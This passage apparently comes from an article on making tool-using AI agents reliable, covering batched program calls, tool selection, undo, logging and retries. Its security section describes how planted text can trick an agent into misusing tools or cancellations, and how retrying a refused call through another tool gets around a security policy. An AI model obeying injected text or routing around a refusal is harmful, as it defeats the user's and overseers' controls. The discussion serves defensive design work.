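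Another compromise is to have the model write its calls as a short program. Suppose an assistant has to email grades to 30 students. With separate calls, the model copies 30 grades and 30 addresses, and at 99% accuracy per call it gets them all right 74% of the time. A program can copy each grade directly from the database in a loop. But one mistake in the loop could affect all 30 students, and if the program stops after the sixteenth email, running it again could send the first 16 twice. In Li's tests, batches that broke off halfway led to duplicates 25% of the time without keys and never with them. If the model writes the program too early, it also has to write code for results it hasn't seen, as CaMeL's planner did.

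A model that chooses its own steps also needs a short list of tools, because long lists lead to worse choices. Software can load only the tools that seem relevant, but it may guess wrong. For example, the request "Move Thursday's dinner" doesn't mention a booking service, and the assistant may learn that there is a reservation only when it opens the calendar, so it needs a way to search for more tools during the task. Another option is to provide fewer, broader tools. *Agent-First Tool API* reports a test in which agents needed 3.2 calls per task with its interface and 4.8 with a conventional one. If each call succeeds 95% of the time, that difference alone would raise the task success rate from 78% to 85%.

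### Where recovery helps or hurts security

Several of these measures also limit what an attacker can do. Loading few tools leaves less for an attacker to misuse through planted text, and choosing them before reading any outside text helped in AgentDojo. GoEX chooses credentials from the user's request, so a malicious web page cannot add bank credentials to the list. Undo can restore a deleted file or a changed sales record, but it cannot reverse the theft of an email.

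Holding messages back gives software time to inspect them together with everything else the agent did. Chen and colleagues report that Cordon detected violations spread over several steps that existing defences missed. However, delay alone does not stop an attack. If every step of a task succeeds, Atomix will send an attacker's message along with the user's, unless the developer has added a check.

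Jin and colleagues point out that after an attack, a company without a log of calls and decisions may be unable to tell which one caused the damage. RAC's log also makes it possible to reverse some of the damage. But logs and saved progress contain private data, which makes them another target for thieves. Stripe warns developers not to put email addresses in idempotency keys for a similar reason. Saved progress can also preserve an attack, because restoring a context that contained a malicious invitation brings the invitation back.

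Automatic retries give planted text more chances to work, and they are especially risky after a refusal. When a call fails, RAC may look for another tool that does the same job. This is sensible if a server is down, but if a security policy blocked the call, trying another tool amounts to trying to get around the policy. The software has to treat a refusal as final and retry only after a genuine fault.

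Undo can also conflict with narrow permissions. A token that lets the assistant book one table on Saturday may not let it cancel the booking. If the user also grants the right to cancel, an attacker could plant text that tricks the assistant into misusing it. An attacker might also force cancellations without tricking it, because making the last step of an errand fail can cause a system like RAC to cancel all the earlier steps.
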